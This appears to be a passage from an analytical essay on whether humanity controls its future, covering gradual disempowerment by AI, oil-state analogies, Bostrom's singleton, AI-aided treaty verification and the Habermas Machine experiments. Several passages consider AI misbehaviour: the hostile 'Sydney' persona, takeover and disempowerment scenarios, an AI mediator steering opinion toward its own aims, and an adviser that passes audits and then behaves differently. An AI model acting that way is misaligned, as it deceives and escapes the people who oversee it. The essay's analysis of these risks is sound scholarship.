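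Most governments apparently find it easier to agree on when to declare an emergency than on who gets the vaccines afterwards. They agreed sooner on amendments to the International Health Regulations, which created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency" and took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States rejected the amendments.

### Great reserves or late ones?

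An optimist can point out that people showed an enormous capacity for collective action in these emergencies. If the United States could shift 40 per cent of its national income to a new purpose in three years, rich countries can afford to shift 3 or 4 per cent to clean energy or disease surveillance. Their failure to do so reflects their priorities, which people can change.

Emergencies may also make humanity look less capable than it is, because people forget the ones that end early. The WHO issued a global alert about SARS in March 2003. By July, health workers had broken the last known chains of transmission, after about 8,000 cases and fewer than 800 deaths. SARS was much easier to contain than COVID-19, a related disease, because people mostly passed it on after they had fallen ill, but containing it still required people to notice the outbreak and act.

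Sceptics reply that countries use this capacity late, one at a time, and against threats that anyone can see. They are largely right about the first two points, but the ozone response is an exception to the third, since governments acted on measurements before most people had felt any harm.

Whether separate national efforts amount to control by humanity depends on how they combine. Lockdowns and vaccine research reinforced each other across borders, because each country that slowed the virus or tested a vaccine also helped others. The war efforts largely cancelled each other out. COVAX required governments to give up something for people abroad, and most would not give up enough. States clearly have latent control over their own economies. Humanity has something close to latent control only when most governments become alarmed at about the same time and what each does for itself also helps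 the rest.

### Changes that ring no alarm

Slow changes are harder to notice and care about, although they leave more time to act. According to Pettit, people might stop and think about their own interests when they are in an unfamiliar situation or one that has hurt them before, when they see others like them doing better, or when their behaviour has drifted while their circumstances stayed the same.

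These signals work better for a country than for humanity. Taiwan had suffered badly from SARS, and its officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day they heard of a strange pneumonia there. A country can also notice that its neighbours have cleaner air or longer lives, but humanity has no neighbours, and it can't learn from an earlier experience of the same irreversible change. Drift is also hard to detect because circumstances change along with behaviour.

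In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline" among his colleagues, who tended to take the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal. Suppose something people value declines by 0.5 per cent a year, and they become alarmed only if they have lost more than 10 per cent of it in the past 20 years. The loss over any 20 years is about 9.5 per cent, so they never become alarmed, even though 63 per cent is gone after 200 years.

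Pettit discusses a related problem of motivation, that one person's contribution to stopping climate change can seem pointless, just as no single pebble turns a few stones into a heap. He replies that each contribution makes it more likely that enough people will contribute. This is a good reason to act once people have recognized the problem, but it doesn't help them recognize it.

People can get around the problem by choosing a number in advance and making someone responsible for responding to it. Many central banks have an inflation target of about 2 per cent and raise interest rates when prices grow faster than that, long before most people would call it a crisis. But a number alone is not enough. The world's average temperature for 2024 was more than 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level, according to the World Meteorological Organization, and no institution could make governments respond.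 For other slow changes, such as a gradual loss of human influence to AI, governments haven't even agreed on what to measure.

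## If nobody steers civilization, what could humans lose to AI?

People could lose influence to AI even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run them. If AI did that work, whoever ran a company or a government would have less reason to care what most people want. This could happen through many small decisions to replace people with cheaper or faster AI, without any AI seeking power.

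The argument requires only that people have influence, not that humanity ever steered civilization. Workers can win higher wages by going on strike even if none of them has a plan for society.

### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims, some much better supported than others.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though not automatically | Evidence from the present and recent past, with terrible exceptions |
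| People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work | Good evidence that voting and buying matter; the role of dependence is an interpretation of history |
| If these systems depend less on people, people will have less influence over them | Projection, with oil-rich states as a partial precedent |
| Where harmful conduct already pays, AI will pursue it more effectively | Projection, with some support from simulations |
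| Drift in one system will make the others worse | Evidence that power spreads between systems; projection that the damage will build up |
| People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to survive | Projection |

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and labour has received about 60 per cent of output for over a century. A nurse can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and because somebody pays for her work. If employers replaced most people with AI, businesses would earn more by serving whoever still had money. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms toward replacing people, since a firm whose managers check every decision would be slower than its rivals. They also expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will take, which would make them easier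 to replace.

Governments rely on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this reliance led rulers to give their subjects more say. Soldiers can also refuse orders. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A government with automated weapons might not face that obstacle.

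Harmful customs have also had a natural limit, because a belief that killed everyone who held it would have nobody left to pass it on. AI could remove this limit by creating and spreading ideas itself. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, so the example shows only how AI might begin to spread ideas itself.

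Groups with power in one system can also use it to gain power in another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence laws and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues think that even attempts to help could backfire. Suppose a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income. People would have money to spend, but they would depend for it on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

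The drift could begin before AI competes with people on its own. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are faster, but the assistants distort the human members' judgement, important work could move away from what people value even though a person approves all of it. The study's data come from individual chatbot users, so what it says about whole economies is a projection.

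### How much could people withhold?

A simple model shows why it matters whether an economy depends on people. In the model, total output is the sum of what people produce and what machines produce. If people produce 60 per cent and all stop work, output falls by 60 per cent, so whoever runs the economy has a strong reason to bargain with them. If people produce 5 per cent and all stop work, output falls by only 5 per cent, about as much as in a bad recession.

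People have more leverage than this today, because most machines are useless without someone to run them. Economists often represent this by multiplying the contributions of machines and labour, for example as *Y* = *K*⁰·⁴*L*⁰·⁶, where *Y* is output, *K* is machines and *L* is labour. In this model, workers in a competitive market earn 60 per cent of income, but output falls to zero if they all leave.

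| Share of people who stop work | Loss if contributions multiply | Loss if they add and people produce 60% | Loss if they add and people produce 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 34% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Nine in ten | 75% | 54% | 4.5% |
| All | 100% | 60% | 5% |

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out how an economy could change from multiplying to adding. He assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy and food production as examples. A growing economy has to automate all its bottlenecks eventually, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold it back. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

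*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is total computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace every worker, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. Workers' share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which is also the share of output they could withhold. It tends towards zero as *Q* grows.

People's share of the economy can shrink even if wages don't fall, and Restrepo finds that on average wages would end up higher than before. Suppose people produce 60 units and machines 40, and machine output then doubles every five years while people's output stays the same. After about 24 years machines produce 1,140 units, and people's 60 units are only 5 per cent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They use the term absolute disempowerment for the case where AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford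 necessities.

People might also keep their jobs. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's view that nobody will bother to automate most human work, because it isn't important enough. If he is right, low unemployment wouldn't show that people had kept their leverage.

Restrepo's results follow from his assumptions and are not a forecast. His figures suggest the conditions are some way off. He cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹ operations a second. Even at the lowest estimate he uses, eight billion brains would perform about 8 × 10²⁴. By this measure, computing power would have to grow about 150,000-fold before people's share fell to 5 per cent. Much less growth would be enough if AI could do the same work with less computing than a brain.

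The additive model leaves out ownership, law and force. People who own machines can threaten to switch them off as well as to stop working. Laws can give people an income or a vote whether or not they work. An armed public can be dangerous to ignore, while a government with automated police could easily break a strike. The model also treats all work alike. A few thousand technicians who kept the data centres running could stop far more than their share of output, at least until robots replaced them, but people in general wouldn't have that leverage.

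### Do oil states show what happens?

Some governments, in what political scientists call rentier states, get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and depend little on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a precedent, because rulers who don't have to collect taxes can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and untaxed citizens take less part in politics. Citizens of Qatar, for example, live comfortably and pay no income tax, but they can't vote out the emir.

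Many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies, a pattern often called the political resource curse. But oil may not be the cause, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because it failed to develop other industries. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a short research survey from NYU DRI, describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that countries with abundant resources tended to have better institutions and faster growth. They argue that conflict and poor institutions lead to dependence on resources.

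Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with itself over time. They did not find that dependence on oil or minerals undermines democracy. The published version used data going back to 1800, which Andersen and Ross reanalysed in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. They attribute this to governments in developing countries, which began in the 1970s to capture oil income that foreign companies had previously taken.

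If Andersen and Ross are right, who receives the money from AI matters a great deal. A government that owned the AI companies would be more like an oil state after 1980 than a government that had to tax many private owners would be. But the evidence is still disputed. In *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross thinks researchers have learned most of what they can from comparing whole countries and expects more from studies within countries.

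Norway's history suggests that resource wealth doesn't have to weaken democracy. Norway was already a stable democracy when an oil company found the country's first large oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. Citizens may therefore be able to protect themselves by building strong institutions before the money arrives. But every oil state has still needed people. Qatar relies on a large foreign workforce, and every ruler needs soldiers and police. Governments that could automate these jobs too would depend on people less than any oil state does, so the danger may be greater than it has been in oil states.

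### Three different losses

Someone who warns that humanity could lose control to AI may have any of three losses in mind.

| What people could lose | What the loss would look like | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Present influence | What people buy, vote for or refuse to do no longer changes much | The ability to take decisions back |
| Latent control | People can't intervene effectively, even if most governments are alarmed | Influence over details, for example as customers |
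| The chance of ever gaining control | Nobody can build the institutions that collective control would require | A comfortable life and some say in local matters |

These losses can happen separately. People might give up influence by handing most daily decisions to AI, but keep latent control through a reliable way to overrule it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that formal authority could also survive after effective influence had gone. A parliament might still have the authority to shut down an AI that ran the power grid, but hesitate to do so if no engineer knew how to run the grid without it.

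States have more latent control to lose than humanity as a whole. But even if humanity has never had any control, it could lose the chance to gain it. For anyone who thinks competition has always determined humanity's course, this could be the greatest of the three losses.

Bales says humanity is disenfranchised when it loses whatever influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilization. This includes influence that people don't have yet but would have gained. The definition applies to humanity as a whole, so most people could be powerless without humanity being disenfranchised. If one human dictator ruled the world, for example, a human would still be making the decisions.

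Bales imagines AI systems that leave people most of the Earth's resources and use the rest of the galaxy to build their own civilization. People could govern themselves and live well, but would have no say in most of what civilization became. Bales leaves open whether this would be disempowerment. He adds that if the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, this arrangement might even be just once it existed, though that wouldn't make creating them a good idea.

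Bales considers the case for radical disempowerment speculative. But he is assessing a takeover in which AI systems seek power for themselves, and he thinks disenfranchisement is most plausible if their goals cover long periods and require vast resources. Kulveit and colleagues assume neither power-seeking nor such goals. Bales acknowledges that many systems with modest goals might together produce the same result, but sets that possibility aside. His doubts about a takeover therefore don't count directly against gradual disempowerment.

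### Could owners and voters keep control?

In a 2025 interview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin put to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, the objection that people don't have to work to have influence. If people own all the AI systems, the profits go to them, and they should then be richer and more powerful than ever.

Duvenaud replies that owners can lose their position in a growing economy. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. These examples show owners losing influence, but they are less convincing as evidence that owners can lose everything. The Duke of Westminster's family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. The aristocracy also lost its power to other people, so humanity as a whole lost no power.

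Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't live on a small share of AI's output for ever. If the economy grew to 1,000 times its present size, 1 per cent of it would be ten times what the world produces today. But he worries that people would be vulnerable, because their property rights would depend on institutions that no longer gained anything from humans. People might live in luxury for a long time, then have to justify their use of land or energy once it became scarce.

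Ownership would also protect only owners. The richest tenth of American households hold close to nine tenths of the shares that households own, and billions of people own no shares. If owners kept control, some humans would still shape civilization, but most people could lose nearly all their influence.

Retired people are better evidence that voters can keep influence without working. Pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich countries, although the people who receive them no longer work. But workers support pensions partly because they have parents and expect to retire themselves. A country where hardly anyone works would have no such arrangement between workers and retirees, so pensioners are only partial evidence.

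Duvenaud thinks competition between countries would leave governments little choice, whichever party voters elected. He also thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing to do but protest, governments would restrict protest to survive. Wiblin points out that people with more free time and AI assistants might at first have more political power. Duvenaud answers that this power would provoke the crackdown. Both of Duvenaud's predictions are guesses about how governments would behave.

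Even so, Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz also calls gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome, even if AI is loyal to its users. He doubts that humans would survive it for long. These are personal judgements about a situation without a close precedent, and nobody can yet check them against a record of similar forecasts.

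### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and also Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes how many smaller harms from AI could accumulate until society collapses. He thinks both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, protest movements and political conflict. He also thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely because the United States, China and the European Union will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.

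Jedlička expects people to act before AI becomes powerful enough to replace them. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sharp break in society that people cause by acting on the expectation of transformative AI. For instance, enough people might fear an uncontrollable AI that governments stop companies from building one, in which case predicting such an AI would have prevented it. The statements and company pauses of 2026 are early signs of such a response, but they have not yet redirected AI development.

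Jedlička overstates how one-sided the gradual disempowerment argument is. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether governments, markets and culture could correct one another, and explain why they expect this to fail. They also propose countermeasures, including taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and limits on AI ownership of assets. But they say little about open conflict, and Jedlička is right that a society in which millions of people lose their livelihoods is unlikely to stay calm.

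His historical examples suggest that resistance works best while people are hard to replace. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their trade, but the government sent in troops and the machines spread. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won limits on the use of AI. The studios had no other good source of scripts. If AI could have written good scripts, the strike would have cost them much less.

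Differences between countries may not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries turn down AI's economic benefits to preserve human influence, the strongest economies could be in the countries where people have the least influence. This is another multipolar trap, and its strength depends on how threatened the more cautious countries feel. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

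### Did dependence on people ever protect them?

Another objection is that systems nobody steered have often treated people terribly while depending on them completely. Sugar planters in the Caribbean needed enslaved workers but worked them to death because they could buy others, and in many colonies more of these workers died than were born. This counts against Duvenaud's claim that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues accept that past societies produced abhorrent outcomes, and claim only that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

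The sugar colonies weaken the idea that dependence on human work is enough to make a system serve people. They also suggest that being hard to replace gives workers some protection. The planters depended on labour in general but not on any particular labourer. AI could put nearly everyone in a similar position, since an employer or a government could replace any worker with some computing power.

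Moral conviction can protect people too. British campaigners helped end slavery in the empire although they had little to gain themselves. People who no longer had any economic value might likewise benefit from others' concern, including the concern of AI systems if developers managed to give them any. But the campaigners could pressure Parliament because politicians had reason to fear public opinion, and gradual disempowerment would remove much of that reason.

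Competition between societies has tended to favor large populations. Early farmers outnumbered foragers, and larger populations helped societies win wars. If machines did the farming and fighting, a society could outcompete its rivals with very few people. The effect would depend on how fierce the competition was. A country with no dangerous rivals could afford to keep its people in comfort, much as Britain could afford to suppress the slave trade.

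## Could advanced AI let humanity steer for the first time?

AI could take away the influence people have, but it might also help humanity gain general control for the first time. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi treats this as an open question. He agrees with Murphy that nobody chose farming, but adds that Stone Age people had no way to make such a choice together. Their failure to do so is therefore a poor guide to what people could do with better technology.

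### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Assadi's "evolutionary future" need not be bad. If several powers compromise and none gets quite what it wanted, he still counts the result as chosen. He also excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

He suspects that people today are unusually free to ignore competition. Many countries restrict nuclear power, for instance, although he thinks more of it would make them more competitive. People can make such choices because incomes are far above subsistence, and because technology changes so fast that selection has little time to eliminate uncompetitive practices. If growth and invention eventually stopped, both protections could disappear.

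Assadi thinks any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. The first is a world government that bans practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to spread. Political units have tended to grow over the millennia, but no state has ruled the world. States might gradually give up power to an international body, or one country might conquer the rest. Assadi imagines an economic boom that takes a country from 15 per cent of world output to 95 per cent. Its economy would have to grow more than 100-fold relative to everyone else's, which would take about 49 years at 10 per cent a year if the others did not grow. But the boom might reach several countries at once, and a poor country with nuclear weapons could still resist.

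States could also agree to limit what they do without a common ruler, as they did in phasing out CFCs. Assadi calls this strong multilateral coordination and thinks new technology could make it easier, though he isn't confident that technology will favour honesty over deception.

The remaining possibility is a strong defensive advantage. A society that nobody can attack successfully can ignore its rivals. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands were in this position until farmers had ships that could reach them. Some writers think distances in space could protect future societies in the same way, but Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour defence.

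He combines the three in a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives each condition an even chance when the earlier ones fail gets a lower bound of 12.5 per cent. To get a bound below 1 per cent, they would have to give each condition a chance of more than 78 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might choose not to restrain competition.

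The calculation assumes that humanity cannot choose its future if all three conditions fail. That is plausible if "strong" coordination means enough to stop the most harmful competition, but the result then depends heavily on how much coordination that takes. States might coordinate on a few dangerous technologies and compete over everything else.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom is more doubtful that independent powers could restrain themselves. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argues that avoiding disaster in the long run may require people to control their own evolution, which would require a singleton. He imagines digital minds that can copy themselves. Minds that enjoy art or rest would earn less than minds that only work, so they could pay for fewer copies. Eventually, the most successful minds might not be conscious.

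A singleton could change which minds do best. Suppose tireless minds each produce 100 units and minds that rest produce 80. If there are equal numbers of each, a tax of 10 on each tireless mind could fund a grant of 10 to each mind that rests, leaving them all with 90. A single country could do the same, but tireless minds elsewhere would keep their 100 and might outgrow that country.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a world government, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules, or even a moral code that everyone finds it worthwhile to follow and enforce.

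Under this broad definition, every singleton can solve global coordination problems, so it is less surprising that solving them seems to require one. The Montreal Protocol solved one such problem while states remained independent. Bostrom's argument is stronger for competition between minds that multiply, because a single group that refused to cooperate could eventually outnumber everyone else, so a treaty to prevent this would have to include everyone and never lapse.

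The danger of a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket", as Bostrom puts it. If one state ruins its economy today, its people can emigrate or copy a more successful neighbour, or a neighbour can invade. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, because it would have no neighbours. A good singleton could preserve different societies within itself, but they would depend on it continuing to do so.

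### Checking and keeping agreements

AI might instead help states coordinate while they remain independent. One obstacle is that states can't always prove what they are doing without giving away secrets. The United States rejected inspections of biological laboratories partly for this reason. An AI inspector could in principle read a laboratory's records, report only whether the laboratory had complied, and delete everything else. Assadi mentions cryptographic methods that similarly let people prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

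Better detection also makes smaller penalties effective. In the example of the polluted sea, the penalty had to exceed 8 when inspectors caught one dumper in four. If AI helped them catch four in five, a penalty above 2.5 would be enough.

But false alarms are a problem when cheating is rare. Suppose 5 of 10,000 laboratories are making weapons, and an AI inspector detects 90 per cent of cheats but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest laboratories. It would raise about 104 alarms, of which only four or five would be correct. Governments would still need people to investigate the alarms, and a cheat could claim that its own was false.

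They would also have to trust the software. In 2015 a programming contest asked for code that would appear to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads honestly but would accept fakes. The winning program let a tiny amount of nuclear material pass as a warhead. Modern AI may be harder to check than such a program, because even its developers can't tell from its code why it produces a given output.

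States that trust each other's information may still doubt each other's promises. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60–40 and avoid the fighting, but the stronger country might then use its share to demand more.

One remedy is for each side to pay a deposit that it automatically loses if it cheats. A state that gains 2 by dumping waste would have no reason to do so if it lost a deposit of 3. Nobody would have to take on the burden of punishing it afterwards, which largely avoids the second-order free-rider problem. But somebody has to hold the money, and Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, so other governments know that money they keep abroad can be frozen. A deposit also doesn't make a state join the agreement.

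Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement without further orders. These bots could make promises much more credible if both sides were sure that neither had tampered with the machines. But no deposit or bot would deter a state that expected cheating to make it powerful enough to seize the deposit and destroy the bot.

### Seeing further ahead

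Choosing a future requires some idea of where each choice leads. Assadi leaves open whether people can know enough, but he thinks AI assistants could prevent some mistakes. For example, the leaders who went to war in 1914 might have negotiated longer if they had understood that they were starting a total war.

AI forecasts have improved quickly. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best model in its ForecastBench contest had an average error score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for expert human forecasters, and that the gap was narrowing. But such contests mostly cover questions whose answers are known within months, and checking a model's 50-year forecasts would take 50 years.

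Small errors also accumulate. If a forecast depends on 20 developments in a row, and a model has a 95 per cent chance of predicting each correctly, it has only a 36 per cent chance of getting them all right. Popper's argument about future discoveries applies to AI too.

A government that can foresee the next five years and change course every two could steer fairly well without knowing where it will be in a century. AI could help most by showing sooner that a policy has gone wrong, provided somebody has the authority to change it.

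### The Habermas Machine

Researchers have tested AI most directly as a way to find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built mostly at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their experiments involved 5,734 adults in Britain.

In a typical session, about five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to run a simulated election. Its voting rule can pick a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticize the winner, and the system writes new versions. Each question takes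 about 15 minutes.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random as mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not noticeably fairer in summarising everyone's opinions.

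Participants also preferred the revised statements to the first ones in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have done so simply because they had put more work into the revised ones. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 245 people, in which some revised statements came from a machine that had not seen the critiques. Groups still ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that did not.

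Participants' own opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so a group split 80–20 scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly divided question. Reading one another's opinions alone did not have this effect. The researchers replicated the results in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people who roughly matched the British population.

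*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay about the experiments, discusses how such a system might combine large numbers of participants, equal influence and careful discussion, which the political scientist James Fishkin thinks are hard to achieve together. A larger project in 2025 achieved large numbers more clearly than the other two. Nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, voted on one another's proposals for the area, and Google's software summarized the results. The project had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI produced more agreement than ordinary meetings would have.

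People may also be reluctant to use AI mediators. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported in 2025 that the 1,850 people they surveyed in Germany were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse.

### From five people to 200 states

A group that endorses a statement about the voting age doesn't have to carry it out. Nobody in the experiments had to give up money, answer to voters or trust a rival to disarm. The ten states around the polluted sea already agree that they want it clean, but each would still gain by dumping even if they stated that agreement better.

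AI mediation could do more when governments only lack assurance or haven't found a package they would all accept. Small delegations at the Rome conference on the International Criminal Court relied on volunteers for legal advice and translation, and AI could provide both at any negotiation. In the talks on the Pandemic Agreement, an AI mediator could test thousands of ways to share pathogens and vaccines. But no wording can resolve the disagreement between developed and developing countries over who should bear the risk of going without vaccines.

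The Habermas Machine also doesn't solve the discursive dilemma. It takes one question at a time, so a group could endorse three statements that are each sensible but can't all be carried out. AI could point out the conflict, much as Pettit's straw vote does, but somebody would still need the authority to decide which statement to drop.

Trying to include all of humanity could also shut out minority views. Suppose people formed groups of five, and the groups' conclusions were then combined five at a time. If each conclusion followed the majority, a view held by 20 per cent of people would win in about 6 per cent of the first groups and only 0.2 per cent of the second. The Habermas Machine, however, gave minority views more than their proportional weight after processing the critiques, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* In a worldwide system, whoever set that weight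 would have great power.

Written agreement may also leave out part of what makes democracy work. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experimental findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation. The participants wrote to a machine in private, so they could endorse the same text without gaining any of the trust that Miller thinks people need when they lose a vote.

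### Institutions that last for millions of years

Even a successful agreement might not last. Assadi notes that a world government could survive for a million years and still rule for only a tiny part of the time before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, roughly meaning AI that can do nearly all the work humans can, could make much longer-lasting institutions possible.

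Human institutions change because leaders die, successors disagree with them, and later generations reinterpret their instructions. AI officials need not age, and an institution could store exact copies of the systems that understood its original goals, consult them about new situations, and reset any official whose goals had drifted. Loyal AI systems could also do the work of police and soldiers, so a rebellion would have little chance of success.

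Storing the goals would be the easiest part. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies, compares them every month and restores any that differ from the majority. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption in a month, the chance that five or more are corrupted in the same month is about 1 in 8 trillion. On average, the institution would lose its goals less than once every 600 billion years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a single attacker or shared flaw could corrupt them all.

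In their 2022 report, Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, and they assume that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it. The writer Holden Karnofsky had relied on a similar idea to argue that this century could be the most important in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he counts it among the weakest parts of his case and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The 2022 report fills in much of the detail, but nobody has tested such an institution.

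A tyrant could use the same methods. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, points out that the rulers of a worldwide totalitarian state would have no outside society to show them that a better way of life was possible. They could also let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone, and he thinks stagnation could easily make their rule more stable.

Well-meaning founders could do lasting harm too. In 1700 no movement was trying to abolish slavery everywhere. If the governments of the time had fixed their values for ever, even with most of their people's support, they might have made slavery permanent. Control includes the ability to revise goals, so a generation that locked in its goals would take control away from every later one. An institution could instead protect only a procedure for making and changing decisions, though its founders would still have to settle who could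 vote and which changes to forbid.

### Would people really be steering?

AI may speed up competition before it improves coordination. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes AI as the core strategy of many of the world's largest companies, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it. For example, if a new weapon takes ten years to develop, and a treaty against it takes two years to draft and three to ratify, the treaty takes effect before the weapon is ready. If AI cuts development to two years and drafting to almost nothing, but parliaments still need three years to ratify, the treaty takes effect about a year after the weapon is ready.

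Better coordination can also worsen rivalry, because an alliance can use the same tools to organize against its enemies. Governments could respond by developing verification tools before the weapons those tools are meant to detect, an example of differential technological development. This would not require anyone to win a race, but the tools would need funding even though they may bring little profit.

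Even if AI did make steering possible, a few people might do all of it. Assadi says humanity would have chosen its future if "some group of humans" decided what goals to give the AI systems that ran civilization. A company's board could meet that standard, even though humanity as a whole would not be in control. Bostrom argues that setting up a singleton before anyone has a decisive lead could distribute the benefits more fairly. That depends on the leading countries and companies agreeing to share power while they still hope to take all of it.

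People could also end up pursuing the AI's goals while believing they were pursuing their own. A mediator that chose which compromises to propose could gradually move opinion towards what it favoured, even if people voted on every proposal. Tessler and colleagues report that bias in their machine did not cause the shifts they observed. This is reassuring about their machine, but it does not rule out the problem in a more capable system with its own aims.

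The experiment with hidden critiques showed that what people wrote affected what the machine produced. Auditors could test an AI adviser in a similar way, by varying the instructions it receives from the public and checking whether its proposals change to match. An adviser that could recognize the audit might pass it and behave differently afterwards, so people would also need to be able to replace the adviser.
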